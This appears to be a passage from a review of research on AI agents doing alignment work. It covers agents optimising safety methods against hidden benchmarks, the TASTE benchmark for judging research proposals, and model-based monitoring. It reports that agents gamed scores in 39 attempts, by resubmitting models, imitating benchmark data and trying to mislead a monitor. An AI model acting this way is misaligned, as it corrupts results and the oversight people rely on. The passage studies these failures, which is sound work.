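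The agents could see their scores on several benchmarks but never saw another that the researchers had set aside. For all ten failures, the method that scored highest on the visible benchmarks also improved the model on the hidden one. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods also reduced almost all the failures in Petri, an automated audit that simulates scenarios meant to provoke bad behaviour.

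Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably includes some luck. More surprisingly, 30 new runs that started from the researchers' ideas did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

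The hidden benchmark and the larger models make this good evidence that the methods reduce the failures people chose to measure, but weaker evidence that the resulting models are safe. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise, and that agents have nothing to improve against if a failure has no benchmark yet.

### A model that reviews its own work

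In the same study, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods and also helped check for cheating. Before each training run, a monitor running on Opus 4.8 read the code to make sure it did not use benchmark data or copy a stronger model. Afterwards, another monitor scanned the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating, and Opus 4.8 reviewed each suspicious record in full.

It confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, an agent had made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, an agent had tried to mislead the monitor. Some attempts involved more than one of these. None of the 39 became a method that the team reported.

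The 2.4% includes only cases that the monitors flagged and Opus 4.8 then judged to be cheating. If the model doesn't classify a shortcut as cheating when it does research, it may not do so as a reviewer either. People could get a better estimate by reading a random sample of the records that the monitors didn't flag, although they would still miss any cheating they couldn't recognize.

Other safeguards did not depend on Opus 4.8's judgment. The operating system prevented the agents from accessing the hidden benchmark, a separate program ran the evaluation, and some benchmarks used fixed scoring rules. These safeguards are the closest the study comes to outside evidence.

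In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best one brought the model's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Petri had been a separate test for the small models, but here Sonnet 5 used it to guide its search. The improvement in the model's behaviour may therefore be smaller outside Petri.

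People still have a part in the overall judgment. As an informal example, Bowkis and colleagues mention a staff survey in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's published report on that model. Employees who have used a model for weeks have seen how it behaves, so they have some evidence that doesn't depend on its own account. But they have mostly seen it do ordinary work, which gives a model few opportunities to do serious harm.

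### Judging which safety research is worth doing

Choosing what to study is harder to score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two safety research proposals is the one experts prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Safety researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and rated them again. The benchmark contains 92 comparisons in which a researcher was confident and the two scores differed by at least two points.

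The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' favourite 60% of the time, while guessing would score 50%. With so few comparisons, the margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. Several models that do very well on other tests scored close to chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other human experts would agree with the labels 77% of the time.

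The human figure also needs some care, because often no other researcher had rated both proposals in a comparison. Baig and colleagues instead picked one researcher's score at random for each proposal and checked which was higher. In the 50 comparisons where another researcher had rated both, agreement was 83%. The comparisons are also unusually clear cases, since agreement between researchers was only 53% before the discussions and the selection. After discussion, confident ratings agreed 68% of the time with those of people who had taken part in a different conversation, so the discussions may have helped people notice things they had missed, such as a detail in the proposal, and not just made them conform.

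A reader commenting on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the experts nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. By the reader's estimate, the experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. More time might raise both figures. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the labels show which projects experts preferred, not which would have succeeded.

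The low scores fit Carlsmith's view that people and AI systems will find research harder to judge when no experiment can settle the question. They do not contradict the results on the ten failures, because there the agents could learn from benchmarks which ideas worked. But picking a promising proposal is a different task from deciding whether finished research shows that a system is safe, and a model could be poor at one and good at the other.

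A more direct test would use safety research with known errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. Carlsmith suggests a similar test for conceptual work, in which researchers would put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find the ones they had missed. Either experiment would measure how accurate reviewers are on cases with known answers. It would probably overstate their accuracy in general, because the planted mistakes would be ones somebody already knew how to describe, while Bowkis and colleagues worry most about errors nobody has thought of.
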